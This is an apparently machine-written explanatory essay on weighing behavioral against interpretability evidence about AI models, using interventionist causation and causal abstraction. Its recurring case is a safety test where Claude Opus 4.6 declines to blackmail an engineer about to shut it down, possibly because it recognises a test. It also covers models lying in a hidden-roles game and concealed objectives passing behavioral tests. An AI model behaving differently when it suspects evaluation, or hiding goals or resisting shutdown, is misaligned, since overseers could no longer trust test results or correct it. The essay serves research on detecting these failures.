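# When behavioral and mechanistic evidence about an AI system disagree: interventionist causation and causal abstraction

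## Behavioral and internal evidence about an AI system, and how the two come to disagree

Researchers can learn what an AI system is doing by observing its behavior, meaning what it writes or does as they vary its inputs, or by examining its internal states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Behavioral testing is the default way to assess a model. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies internal states and how they produce behavior, is newer and takes more work. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same system, and it is then unclear which to accept.

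A safety test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced a disagreement of this kind. The test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he is about to retire it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and nothing in its written reasoning suggested that it took the scenario for a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined that run with a tool that turns internal states into English text. The text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

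So the refusal has at least two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be unwilling to blackmail anyone in this position, or it may have held back because it recognized a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The transcript would look the same in both cases. The tool's text doesn't settle the matter, since a model could recognize a test and also have no tendency to blackmail. There is also no known correct answer to check against, because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nobody can directly observe what the model believes.

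### What counts as behavioral and as internal evidence

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs. It defines a behavioral study as one that looks at pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* from a finite test set, without examining the internals of *f*. Benchmarks fit this definition, and so does red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

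Behavioral evidence can be much richer than a score. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by persuasion and one by threats. An observer cannot tell them apart from the outcome but can from a record of their actions, and might also do so by changing the circumstances they face. A model's written reasoning and any explanation it gives of itself are also behavior, because both are outputs.

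Internal evidence comes from the activations. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at each token is a long list of numbers called an activation. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers with 3,584 numbers per token at each. Researchers can read these numbers, or change them and let the computation continue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate levels of evidence, in which reading shows what information the activations encode and editing shows whether the model uses it. The word "mechanistic" does not make this distinction clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that some researchers reserve it for work that identifies causes inside the network, while others apply it to any study of a model's internals. "Internal evidence" is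 the broader term and covers both reading and editing.

### Causal models, and the tools for reading and editing

A causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each one that says how its value depends on the others. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small neural network in this form:

*H*₁ = *f*₁(*X*), *H*₂ = *f*₂(*H*₁), *Y* = *f*₃(*H*₂)

Here *X* is the input, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are activations, and *Y* is the output. Overwriting *H*₁ may change *H*₂ and *Y*, but it will not change *X*.

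People can learn very little from exact equations like these, so researchers also propose much simpler causal models of the same system. For example, a language model might be asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In one proposed causal model, the city determines the state, and the state determines the capital. In another, the system has memorized the question and retrieves "Austin" directly. Both predict the correct answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found a representation of "Texas" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and swapped it for "California", which changed the output from Austin to Sacramento. The first causal model predicts this change, but the second doesn't, because it has no variable for the state. A hypothesized mechanism is a causal model that researchers state in advance as a claim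 about how the system gets from input to behavior.

Several tools for reading and editing activations come up again and again in this literature.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of an input from a model's activations. Researchers run the model on many inputs, label each input by hand (as hazardous or harmless, for example), and fit the classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If it predicts accurately on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

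Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and observing the effect. The crudest version sets a neuron's activation to zero. Anthropic's researchers used a more precise version when Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that Claude's activations already represented "rabbit" as the rhyme before it began the second line. When they subtracted the "rabbit" part of the activation, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

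In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the same place in the other. If the second run's answer then shifts toward the first run's, the copied activation carried something the answer depends on.

Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a direction and *α* sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations on two groups of inputs.

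Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that addresses this problem. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of relatively few of them. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most and guesses what it stands for. That guess can be wrong even when the feature is computed correctly.

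The tool in the blackmail case is a natural language autoencoder, which uses two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of *h* from *z* alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the squared distance between *h* and the estimate is small. After training, the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations. This objective does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable; they are readable because of how the researchers initialize the two copies. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than about details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a context that did not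 contain it. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, which can be checked against the context.

### Four patterns of disagreement

Disagreements between the two kinds of evidence sort into four patterns, though one experiment often shows more than one of them.

A state can be present inside a model and leave no trace in its behavior. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 medical cases, of which physicians had judged 144 to be hazardous. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45 percent. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent, which means that, given one random case of each kind, the probe scores the hazardous one higher about 98 times in 100. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a starker example.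 A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to every question in a test of validity and scored exactly 50 percent, although its activations distinguished valid cases from invalid ones. The margin between the model's scores for YES and NO was usually larger for valid cases, but YES always scored higher. A tester who could see those scores would not have needed a probe, so how deep a disagreement looks depends partly on how much of the output the tester records.

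In the reverse case, a behavior occurs and researchers find no internal cause for it. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put 38 models into a game of hidden roles in which lying about one's faction was the easiest way to win. Every model lied at least once. In the models whose features they could inspect, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. They suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that this sort of lying may be spread across many features whose labels don't mention deception. Some models played only a couple of games, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary.

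The two kinds of evidence can also disagree when an internal edit fails to change behavior as predicted. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with hazardous cases and held the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. None of the 144 answers changed. But none changed with random features either, so the result does not show whether the hazard features have no effect on the answers or the edit was too weak. DeLeeuw and colleagues had a more useful comparison. Turning down the "deception" features did not stop the lying, but the same method applied to a feature for bananas did stop a model from mentioning bananas.

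Edits can also partly succeed. A strong steering vector led Qwen to catch 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Probes predict poorly where such edits will work. On a set of medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found essentially no correlation between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it.

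*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that an attention pattern (a record of which earlier words a model draws on) predicted which grammatical rule the model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, yet removing the pattern didn't change the model's choice of rule. One reason removals can have no effect is that networks contain backup routes, so when researchers block one route, another takes over. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses this as the "Hydra effect".

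Internal evidence can contradict a model's account of what it did. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. But Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths inside it, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that such mismatches are possible because a model produces its explanation in a separate, later computation, which may not draw on the states that produced the answer.

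A mismatch of this sort can look like deception. Testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the transcript alone might suggest that it was hiding the tool's output. The autoencoder's text indicated that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure. A second method, which traces how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. References to deception appeared in the text only at the point where the model gave its answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted them as a sign that it had registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive.

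### Three answers

What should a researcher conclude when the two kinds of evidence conflict? There are three answers to examine.

One answer is that behavioral evidence should prevail over internal evidence when the two disagree. On this view, people need to know what an AI system will do, and a claim about its internals is useful only to the extent that it improves those predictions. *Pando* (2026) applies this standard to interpretability tools by testing whether they help an investigator predict a model's decisions better than questioning the model does. Cherep and colleagues come close to this answer when they argue that AI agents need systematic behavioral tests like those for animals and people, though they present such tests as a complement to interpretability.

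Another view is that internal evidence should prevail, at least on the questions that matter most for safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, observe that a model that conceals an objective during testing behaves the same in those tests as a model with nothing to conceal. They want the law to limit the weight given to behavioral evidence, and outside evaluators to have access to probes and activation patching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise calls behavioral tests necessary but insufficient. Few people hold this view without reservation, and Seth and Sankarapu write that interpretability is not yet mature enough to verify on its own what behavioral tests cannot.

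The remaining answer gives neither source priority and treats both kinds of evidence as tests of a single hypothesized mechanism. It rests on causal abstraction, which Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as the theory that a coarser causal model can faithfully simplify a more detailed one. The researcher writes down the simple model, specifies which internal states correspond to each variable, and predicts the effects of changing inputs and of editing activations. When a prediction fails, either the hypothesis is wrong or the test relied on a false assumption, such as that a probe reads the state it is supposed to read. Further tests are needed to determine which.

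The three answers lead to different next steps in the blackmail case. Someone who trusts behavior would run Opus 4.6 through many more scenarios, some of them much more realistic, and would use the autoencoder's text only if it helped predict the results. Someone who trusts internal evidence would give the refusal little weight unless the signs of suspicion were discredited. Someone who takes the third view would first write down the suspected mechanism, which is that the model refrains from blackmail because it recognizes a test. If that is right, the model should blackmail more often when steering suppresses the recognition and when a scenario is convincing enough not to trigger it. If only one of those changes had the predicted effect, the researcher would have to revise the mechanism or find a flaw in one of the experiments.

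## What makes a test causal: interventions on inputs and on internal states

In the blackmail case, steering changes an internal state of the model, while rewriting the scenario changes its input. The results can bear on the same mechanism only if both methods test for causes in the same sense. The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation provides a sense of "cause" that applies to both.

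### Woodward's account

On the interventionist account, *C* causes *E* if some intervention on *C* would change *E*. Woodward set out the idea in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and developed it in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) and the book *Making Things Happen* (2003). The main difficulty is defining what counts as an intervention, because some ways of changing *C* provide no evidence about its effects.

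In one of Woodward's examples, a drop in atmospheric pressure causes a low barometer reading and, separately, a storm. Readings therefore predict storms, and an experimenter who changed the reading by changing the pressure would see the storms change too. To test whether the reading itself causes storms, Woodward suggests choosing a high or low reading with a random number generator and driving a nail through the dial to hold it there. The readings would then stop predicting storms. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes *P*(storm | reading = low) for the probability of a storm when someone observes a low reading, and *P*(storm | do(reading = low)) for the probability when someone forces the reading low. Observing a low reading raises the probability of a storm, but forcing one does not change it.

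The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions from the 2003 book. A process *I* is an intervention on *C* with respect to *E* if:

1. *I* is the only cause of *C*'s value, so it overrides whatever normally determines *C*.
2. *I* does not cause *E* by a route that bypasses *C*.
3. Nothing that causes *I* also affects *E* by a route that bypasses *C*.
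4. *I* leaves every other cause of *E* unchanged, except those on the path from *I* through *C* to *E*.

A drug trial can violate these conditions if patients know whether they received the drug. Hope may then help the treated patients recover even if the drug does nothing, so the assignment affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. A trial can also violate the conditions if doctors give the drug to healthier patients, because health then influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death also causes recovery, but this doesn't violate the conditions because the death lies on the path from the drug to recovery.

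These conditions use causal terms, so the account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. Woodward accepts this but denies that the account is viciously circular, because checking the conditions requires knowing about other causal relations, but not whether *C* causes *E*. A natural process that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention, even if no human experimenter is involved.

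Some philosophers think the conditions are unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Reutlinger's argument that we need only imagine *C* taking a new value, without asking what process could bring this about. The dispute hardly matters for a single activation, which a researcher can simply overwrite. It matters more for a variable like "recognizes a test", because a researcher has to decide which activations to edit before changing it. The recognition consists of those activations, so the researcher shouldn't hold them fixed as if they were rival causes. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (Woodward, 2011) argues that mistakes about what to hold fixed undermine the standard arguments against such higher-level causes.

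### Invariance and what-if questions

A generalization is invariant, in Woodward's sense, if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. The range of changes over which it holds is its domain of invariance. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, is invariant because heating a gas in a rigid container raises the pressure as the law predicts. Woodward's contrasting example is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a particular day were dimes. It is not invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime. The generalization would still have held if Mars had been somewhere else, but the position of Mars is not one of the variables it relates.

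Invariant generalizations can explain things because we can use them to answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The gas law explains a gas's pressure because we can use it to calculate what the pressure would have been at other temperatures and volumes. A generalization can predict correctly and still be no help with such questions. For example, men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant, but they wouldn't get pregnant without the pills either, so the pills don't explain why they aren't pregnant.

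A hypothesized mechanism in an AI system should likewise imply how the output would differ if the input or some internal state had a different value. Invariance comes in degrees, so a mechanism that holds only for English prompts, or only at moderate steering strengths, can still explain behavior within those limits, provided the researcher states them.

### Editing a prompt and editing an activation

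Nothing inside a network affects the prompt it receives, so a tester who chooses the prompt determines it completely. Replacing one prompt with another is therefore an intervention on the prompt as a whole. Overwriting an activation is also an intervention, on that activation, because the edit replaces the value the earlier layers computed and can affect the output only through the numbers it changes.

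Researchers usually want to know the effect of one property, such as how realistic a scenario is or whether the model recognizes a test, rather than the effect of a whole prompt or activation. Editing the prompt or the activation can fail to isolate that property.

Suppose a tester makes the blackmail scenario more realistic by adding details about the company and about Kyle. If the details also make Kyle more sympathetic, any change in the rate of blackmail might be due to sympathy. The rewrite then has a second way to affect the output, as the assignment did in the drug trial. Testers can reduce this risk by using minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one respect, or by trying many rewrites that have little in common except the added realism.

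A steering vector can also affect behavior through something other than the concept it is meant to represent. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a vector may combine several concepts, and that an edit's effect may depend on how strongly the researcher applies it. Worse, an edit can produce the predicted behavior by a route the model does not normally use. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites evidence that this happens when researchers patch only part of an activation, and that the usual checks do not catch it.

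Steering also falls short of the 2003 conditions in a more technical way. They require the intervention to be the only cause of *C*'s value, but a steered activation *h* + *αv* still depends on *h*, and so on the prompt. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* distinguishes hard interventions, such as setting a neuron to zero, from soft ones, which alter how a network computes a value without fixing it. Steering is soft in this sense, but it can still satisfy Woodward's 2000 version, which requires only that the change in *C* be entirely due to the intervention. In practice, this means comparing runs with and without the vector on the same prompts.

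Editing the prompt and editing the model's internal states intervene on different variables, even when both edits succeed. Making a scenario more convincing may stop the model from recognizing a test, but it isn't an intervention on that recognition, because the new text can affect the output in other ways. Steering the internal states against recognition leaves the prompt unchanged, so it can't show which features of the prompt trigger recognition.

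A small example, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why prompt edits alone may not be enough. Suppose that a feature *X* of the input affects an internal state *H*, and that both affect the output *Y*:

*H* = *aX* + *U*

*Y* = *bX* + *cH* + *V*

*U* and *V* stand for all other influences. Substituting the equation for *H* into the equation for *Y* gives

*Y* = *dX* + *W*, where *d* = *b* + *ac* and *W* = *cU* + *V*.

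A rival mechanism could keep the equation for *H* but use this shorter equation for *Y*, which would make *H* a by-product with no effect on the output. Both mechanisms imply the same correlations among *X*, *H* and *Y* and the same effect of any change to *X*. If *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3, then raising *X* by 1 raises *Y* by 7 under both. They differ only in the effect of changing *H* directly. Raising *H* by 1 raises *Y* by 3 if *H* is a cause, and has no effect if *H* is a by-product. So a researcher who could edit only *X* could not tell the two mechanisms apart, even with a probe that read *H* perfectly.

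An internal edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. The encyclopedia gives the example of a gene complex that produces a trait and has a backup, which becomes active only when the main complex stops working. Disabling the main complex doesn't change the trait, even though that complex was producing it. To detect its contribution, a geneticist has to keep the backup inactive while varying the main complex. Networks have backups too, so an ablation with no effect shows that the model can produce the behavior without the component, but not that the component contributed nothing to it.

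### Pearl's three rungs and the refusal example

Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

On the rung of association, a researcher collects some prompts that the model refuses and some that it complies with, and trains a probe to predict refusal from *h*, the model's internal representation at one layer. If the probe succeeds, then *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*), where *y* is whether the model refuses. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both *h* and *y*. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*,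 compare a probe to a device that reads ripples on a pond. If someone throws in block letters that spell a word, the device might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think the pond represents the word.

To intervene, the researcher replaces *h* with another value *h*′ and compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)) with the usual refusal rate. If the rate changes, editing this layer affects refusal under the conditions of the experiment. The researcher still cannot conclude that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes may lead to the same behavior. Nor does the result show whether the edit would work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

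A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a certain prompt, would the model have refused had its activations been different? An average effect doesn't answer this, because an edit that raises the overall refusal rate may not change the response to this prompt. If the answer is yes, it may not extend to any other run.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable in practice. Pearl's procedure for evaluating them is to infer what unrecorded factors shaped the actual run, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. This is very hard in medicine because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is easier with neural networks because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes, the output is deterministic for a fixed input and intervention, so a researcher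 can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. If the model's words are sampled at random, the researcher also needs to reuse the same random draws.

Claims about what would have happened with different activations are easier to check than Joshi and colleagues suggest, because a second run with those activations overwritten shows the effect. Their caution applies better to claims about variables like "recognizes a test". Whether overwriting activations removes the recognition depends on the mapping, the rule that specifies which internal states correspond to which variables.

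Behavioral and internal evidence both occur on every rung:

| Rung | Behavioral question | Internal question |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do requests that mention weapons tend to get refusals? | Does a probe's reading predict refusal? |
| Intervention | Does rewording a request change how often the model refuses? | Does overwriting an activation change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this request if one phrase had been different? | Would the model have refused this request if one activation had been different? |

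### When a correlation appears to contradict an intervention

Many apparent conflicts between behavioral and internal evidence arise because the results come from different rungs of the causal ladder, such as observation and intervention. For example, the attention pattern predicted the model's choice of grammatical rule, but removing it made no difference. These findings need not contradict each other, just as a barometer reading predicts a storm even though nailing down the dial does not prevent one.

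Joshi and colleagues describe a similar case involving BERT, an older language model. A probe can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97 percent accuracy. But when researchers removed the information that such probes rely on, BERT's ability to predict words hardly changed, so the model seems to have made little use of that information.

Before deciding which evidence to trust, a researcher should check whether the two results bear on the same question. The probe that separated hazardous from harmless medical cases showed that the model's activations correlated with physicians' judgments. That correlation can exist even though the model failed to flag most of the hazards and edits did not make it flag them.

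Some disagreements remain after this check. The claim that a model *uses* the state a probe reads predicts what will happen when that state is edited. If the edit doesn't have the predicted effect, that is evidence against the claim, unless the edit itself was faulty. Two interventions can also give conflicting results, as when steering a model against recognizing tests increases blackmail but making the scenarios more convincing does not.

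### What a claim should specify

To prevent such confusions, Joshi and colleagues propose that every interpretability claim specify its target quantity (the "estimand"), its class of interventions, and the hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish (the "equivalence class"). Which hypotheses belong to the equivalence class depends on the available tests. In their example, only one of two iron filings is magnetized. Looking at the filings and weighing them will not show which one it is, but a magnet will.

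A claim that certain neurons cause an answer needs to specify the class of interventions, because different edits to the same neurons can have different effects. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses four interventions on the same neurons, all applied only at the last token of the prompt. It sets the neurons to zero, to their average over a separate set of prompts, to their values on some different prompt, or to their values on a designated source prompt. For a two-step question whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba", the margin is the model's score for the first token of "Scar" minus its score for the first token of "Simba". The paper measures the effect of an intervention as the drop in this margin, divided by the original margin. A value above 1 means that the model now prefers "Simba".

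If the refusal rate varies with the steering strength *α*, then the vector *v* can be used to control refusal. This result alone doesn't show that the model represents refusal along *v* and normally uses that representation to decide whether to refuse. For that stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that *v* also works on other kinds of prompts, that its effects are specific, and that it interacts with the rest of the computation as the hypothesized mechanism predicts.

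In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues also found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods supported. This is weak evidence of actual overclaiming, because they judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. They attribute the gap to the field's unsettled terminology, not to unreliable findings.

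In the blackmail case, a claim of the recommended kind might be that steering against a particular "test recognition" vector, within a stated range of strengths, raises the rate of blackmail across a stated set of scenarios. A rise would have at least two possible explanations. The model might have been holding back because it recognized a test, or the steering might also have weakened a general tendency to avoid harm. More convincing scenarios could help separate these explanations, because they can make a test harder to recognize without changing the model's general tendencies.

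## The level at which a mechanism is described

Suppose a language model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. A behavioral tester tries many versions of the request and concludes that the model refused because it judged the request harmful. An interpretability researcher edits the model's activations and concludes that it refused because certain activations took certain values. Both can be right, because the judgment may consist of the activations having those values. Similarly, the pressure in a tire rises because the air gets hotter, and also because the air's molecules move faster.

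That leaves two practical questions: which description to use, and how to tell when two descriptions really do conflict.

### Yablo's pigeon

In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was scarlet" is true on Woodward's account, since swapping the scarlet target for a blue one would stop the pecking. "It pecked because the target was red" is also true, and it is the better explanation, because someone who knew only the claim about scarlet wouldn't know that the pigeon also pecks at maroon. The claim about scarlet lacks what Yablo calls proportionality, which requires a cause to include enough detail to account for its effect, but no more.

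Explaining a model's refusal by citing its exact activations is too specific in the same way as saying that a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecked at a target because it was scarlet. The pigeon would also have pecked at other shades of red. Similarly, if the user rewords the request, the activations change, but the model may well refuse again.

### Woodward's criteria for choosing a level

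Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, treats proportionality as a matter of degree. Among true causal claims about the same effect, he prefers those that more fully represent what the effect depends on. The claim that scarlet causes the pigeon to peck is true but incomplete. A list of every shade, showing whether the pigeon pecks at each, would be as complete as the claim about red, so proportionality allows the coarser description but doesn't require it.

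Woodward adopted this version after Franklin-Hall (2016) gave a counterexample in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*. The counterexample uses a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the variable predicts its behavior perfectly, but it provides no information about how the pigeon responds to other colors. Interpretability experiments can have the same defect. A researcher who compares only requests for bomb-making instructions with requests for cake recipes may find activations that predict refusal perfectly and still not know whether the model is responding to harm or to any mention of explosives.

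Franklin-Hall also objects that proportionality favors causes that lump separate alternatives together. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its cerebellum. Then "a red target, or tickling, or stimulation" covers more ways to get a peck than "a red target" does, but it is a worse explanation of why the pigeon pecked just now. Woodward replies that these are separate variables, because an experimenter can set each one independently. A blindfold would block the effect of the red target but not of the tickling, and a single variable cannot represent that difference. The same mistake is easy to make in the blackmail case, by using one variable called "caution" for both an unwillingness to blackmail and the recognition of a test. That variable would fit Opus 4.6's refusal, but it would hide the distinction the testers care about.

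Stability is how well a causal relationship holds when background conditions change. Suppose judging a request harmful leads to refusal in both English and French, and in both short and long conversations. That relationship is more stable than one between a single neuron and refusal that holds for only one prompt template. Stability can also favor the lower-level description, for example if the neuron's effect is the same everywhere and the supposed judgment has an effect only in some languages.

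A cause is specific to the extent that it gives fine control over the effect. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what the listener hears, because different positions select different stations, while the on/off switch is not. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) mentions specificity alongside proportionality as a way to choose a level. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku was specific, because the model then gave the capital of the chosen state. Zeroing a whole layer would probably have changed the answer too, but without controlling which answer the model gave.

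Woodward's fourth criterion, conditional irrelevance, matters most for comparing behavioral and internal evidence. Let *X* be a high-level variable, *Y* the low-level details, and *E* the effect. *Y* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *X* if:

- changing *X* can change *E*, and so can changing *Y*; but
- once an intervention has fixed *X*, no further change to *Y* that is compatible with that value of *X* changes *E*.

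Once the pigeon's target is red, the shade makes no difference to whether it pecks. Likewise, once a gas has a certain temperature and volume, the positions of its individual molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. Woodward allows for exceptions because a few very unusual arrangements would behave differently. He quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that we need this kind of irrelevance to model a bulldozer without modeling its quarks.

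When conditional irrelevance holds, Woodward considers the high-level explanation no worse than the low-level one, though not necessarily better. Franklin-Hall argues that by his standards the high-level explanation should be worse, because it represents fewer of the features that the effect depends on. Woodward replies in part that his criteria apply only to explanations people can produce, and nobody can derive the stock market from particle physics. This reply is weaker for neural networks, because a computer can print every activation and every step from prompt to output, and Woodward accepts that a derivation can count as produced even if no human can follow it. For a network, then, the case for a high-level explanation rests mostly on whether the remaining details are irrelevant, which researchers can test.

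### Telling a difference of level from a real conflict

Suppose a hypothesized mechanism has one high-level variable, *J*, which represents whether the model judges a request harmful. Under the mapping, *J* = 1 when two activations, *A*₁ and *A*₂, add up to more than 10, and the model refuses when *J* = 1.

One researcher studies a refusal in which *A*₁ = 8 and *A*₂ = 4, and attributes it to the high value of *A*₁. Another studies a refusal in which *A*₁ = 3 and *A*₂ = 9, and reports that *A*₁ did not cause it. The activations add up to 12 in both cases, so both correspond to the same judgment in the mechanism, even though the two reports seem contradictory.

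To check this, a researcher can run the first prompt and overwrite (8, 4) with (3, 9), which changes the activations but not *J*. If the model still refuses, the two reports describe different low-level versions of one high-level cause. If it complies, the reports conflict, because two states that are supposed to be the same judgment have different effects. The researcher should also overwrite (8, 4) with (3, 4), which lowers the sum to 7 and should make the model comply.

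In general, let *g* be the rule that assigns a value of *J* to each set of activations, and let *R* be the model's response. The mechanism predicts that

if *g*(*a*) = *g*(*a*′), then *R* is the same under do(*A* = *a*) and do(*A* = *a*′).

The researcher has to choose *g* before running the test. Otherwise they could explain away any failure by redefining *J*. Causal abstraction extends this idea to mechanisms with many variables.

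The high-level variable can sometimes be kept after a failed test. Woodward thinks facts about neurons probably affect some behavior even after all the psychological variables are fixed, and that the best explanation would then combine the two levels. *Autonomy generalised* extends his account to partial autonomy, where only some low-level details matter. If a model refuses requests it judges harmful except in very long conversations, the description of the mechanism may just need another variable.

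Two findings can also seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Siegel and Craver give the example of a balloon that pops when heated with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law helps explain why the balloon popped, but it doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Explaining the expansion requires describing the molecules. Similarly, "it judged the request harmful" may explain why a model refused, but not how a judgment of harm produces a refusal. An interpretability researcher who finds the behavioral explanation uninformative may be asking how the judgment works.

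Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 really conflicts with the researchers' finding of two parallel paths, because both describe intermediate steps in the same calculation. If Claude had used the schoolbook method it described, removing the carry would change the answer from 95 to 85, but the mechanism the researchers found has no carry.

### The objection from parts and wholes

All of this assumes that researchers can intervene on a high-level variable, which some philosophers deny. Michael Baumgartner raised this objection around 2010 against interventionist accounts of mental causation (the idea that mental states have effects). He and his co-authors later extended it to a theory about neuroscience.

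In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver used mutual manipulability to explain how scientists distinguish the working parts of a mechanism from things that merely happen to be inside it. A part belongs to the mechanism for some behavior if changing the part changes the behavior, and changing the behavior changes the part. For example, a roundworm backs up when something touches its head. Researchers can disable a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, or tap the worm's head and record the neuron's activity. Craver required both changes to be interventions in Woodward's sense.

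Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the second kind of intervention is impossible. Their example is a mimosa plant, which folds its leaves when someone touches it. The folding consists of potassium leaving certain cells, the pressure in those cells dropping, and their tissue collapsing. The argument has four steps:

1. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes. Philosophers express this by saying that the folding supervenes on the activity of the cells.
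2. An intervention on the folding, used to test its effect on the cells, must not affect the cells by any route that bypasses the folding.
3. The folding does not cause the activity of the cells, because it consists of that activity.
4. So anything that changes the folding also changes the cells by a separate route, and is not an intervention.

An intervention on the behavior of the whole is "fat-handed", meaning that it changes more than its intended target. On Craver's criterion, it would follow that no mechanism has any parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter note that interventions on parts are still possible, because a part can sometimes change while the behavior of the whole stays the same.

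The same reasoning leads to what philosophers call causal exclusion, the conclusion that only the low-level states cause anything. In Baumgartner's version, as summarized by Blanchard (2023), showing that a high-level property has an effect would require changing it while holding fixed the physical states that realize it. That is impossible, so the high-level property has no effects. If this is right, the behavioral tester was wrong to say that the model refused because it judged the request harmful, since only the activations caused the refusal.

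### Replies to the objection

Woodward had already responded to the exclusion argument in 2011 by amending his definition of an intervention. On the amended definition, as Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct it, an intervention on *C* may also affect *E* through the states on which *C* supervenes, and the experimenter doesn't have to hold those states fixed. Changing the judgment by editing the activations that make it up can therefore be an intervention on the judgment. *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (Woodward 2022) defends this by arguing that the low-level state is not a confounder, meaning an outside factor that could make the result misleading. Requiring that state to stay fixed would make every high-level variable causally inert by definition.

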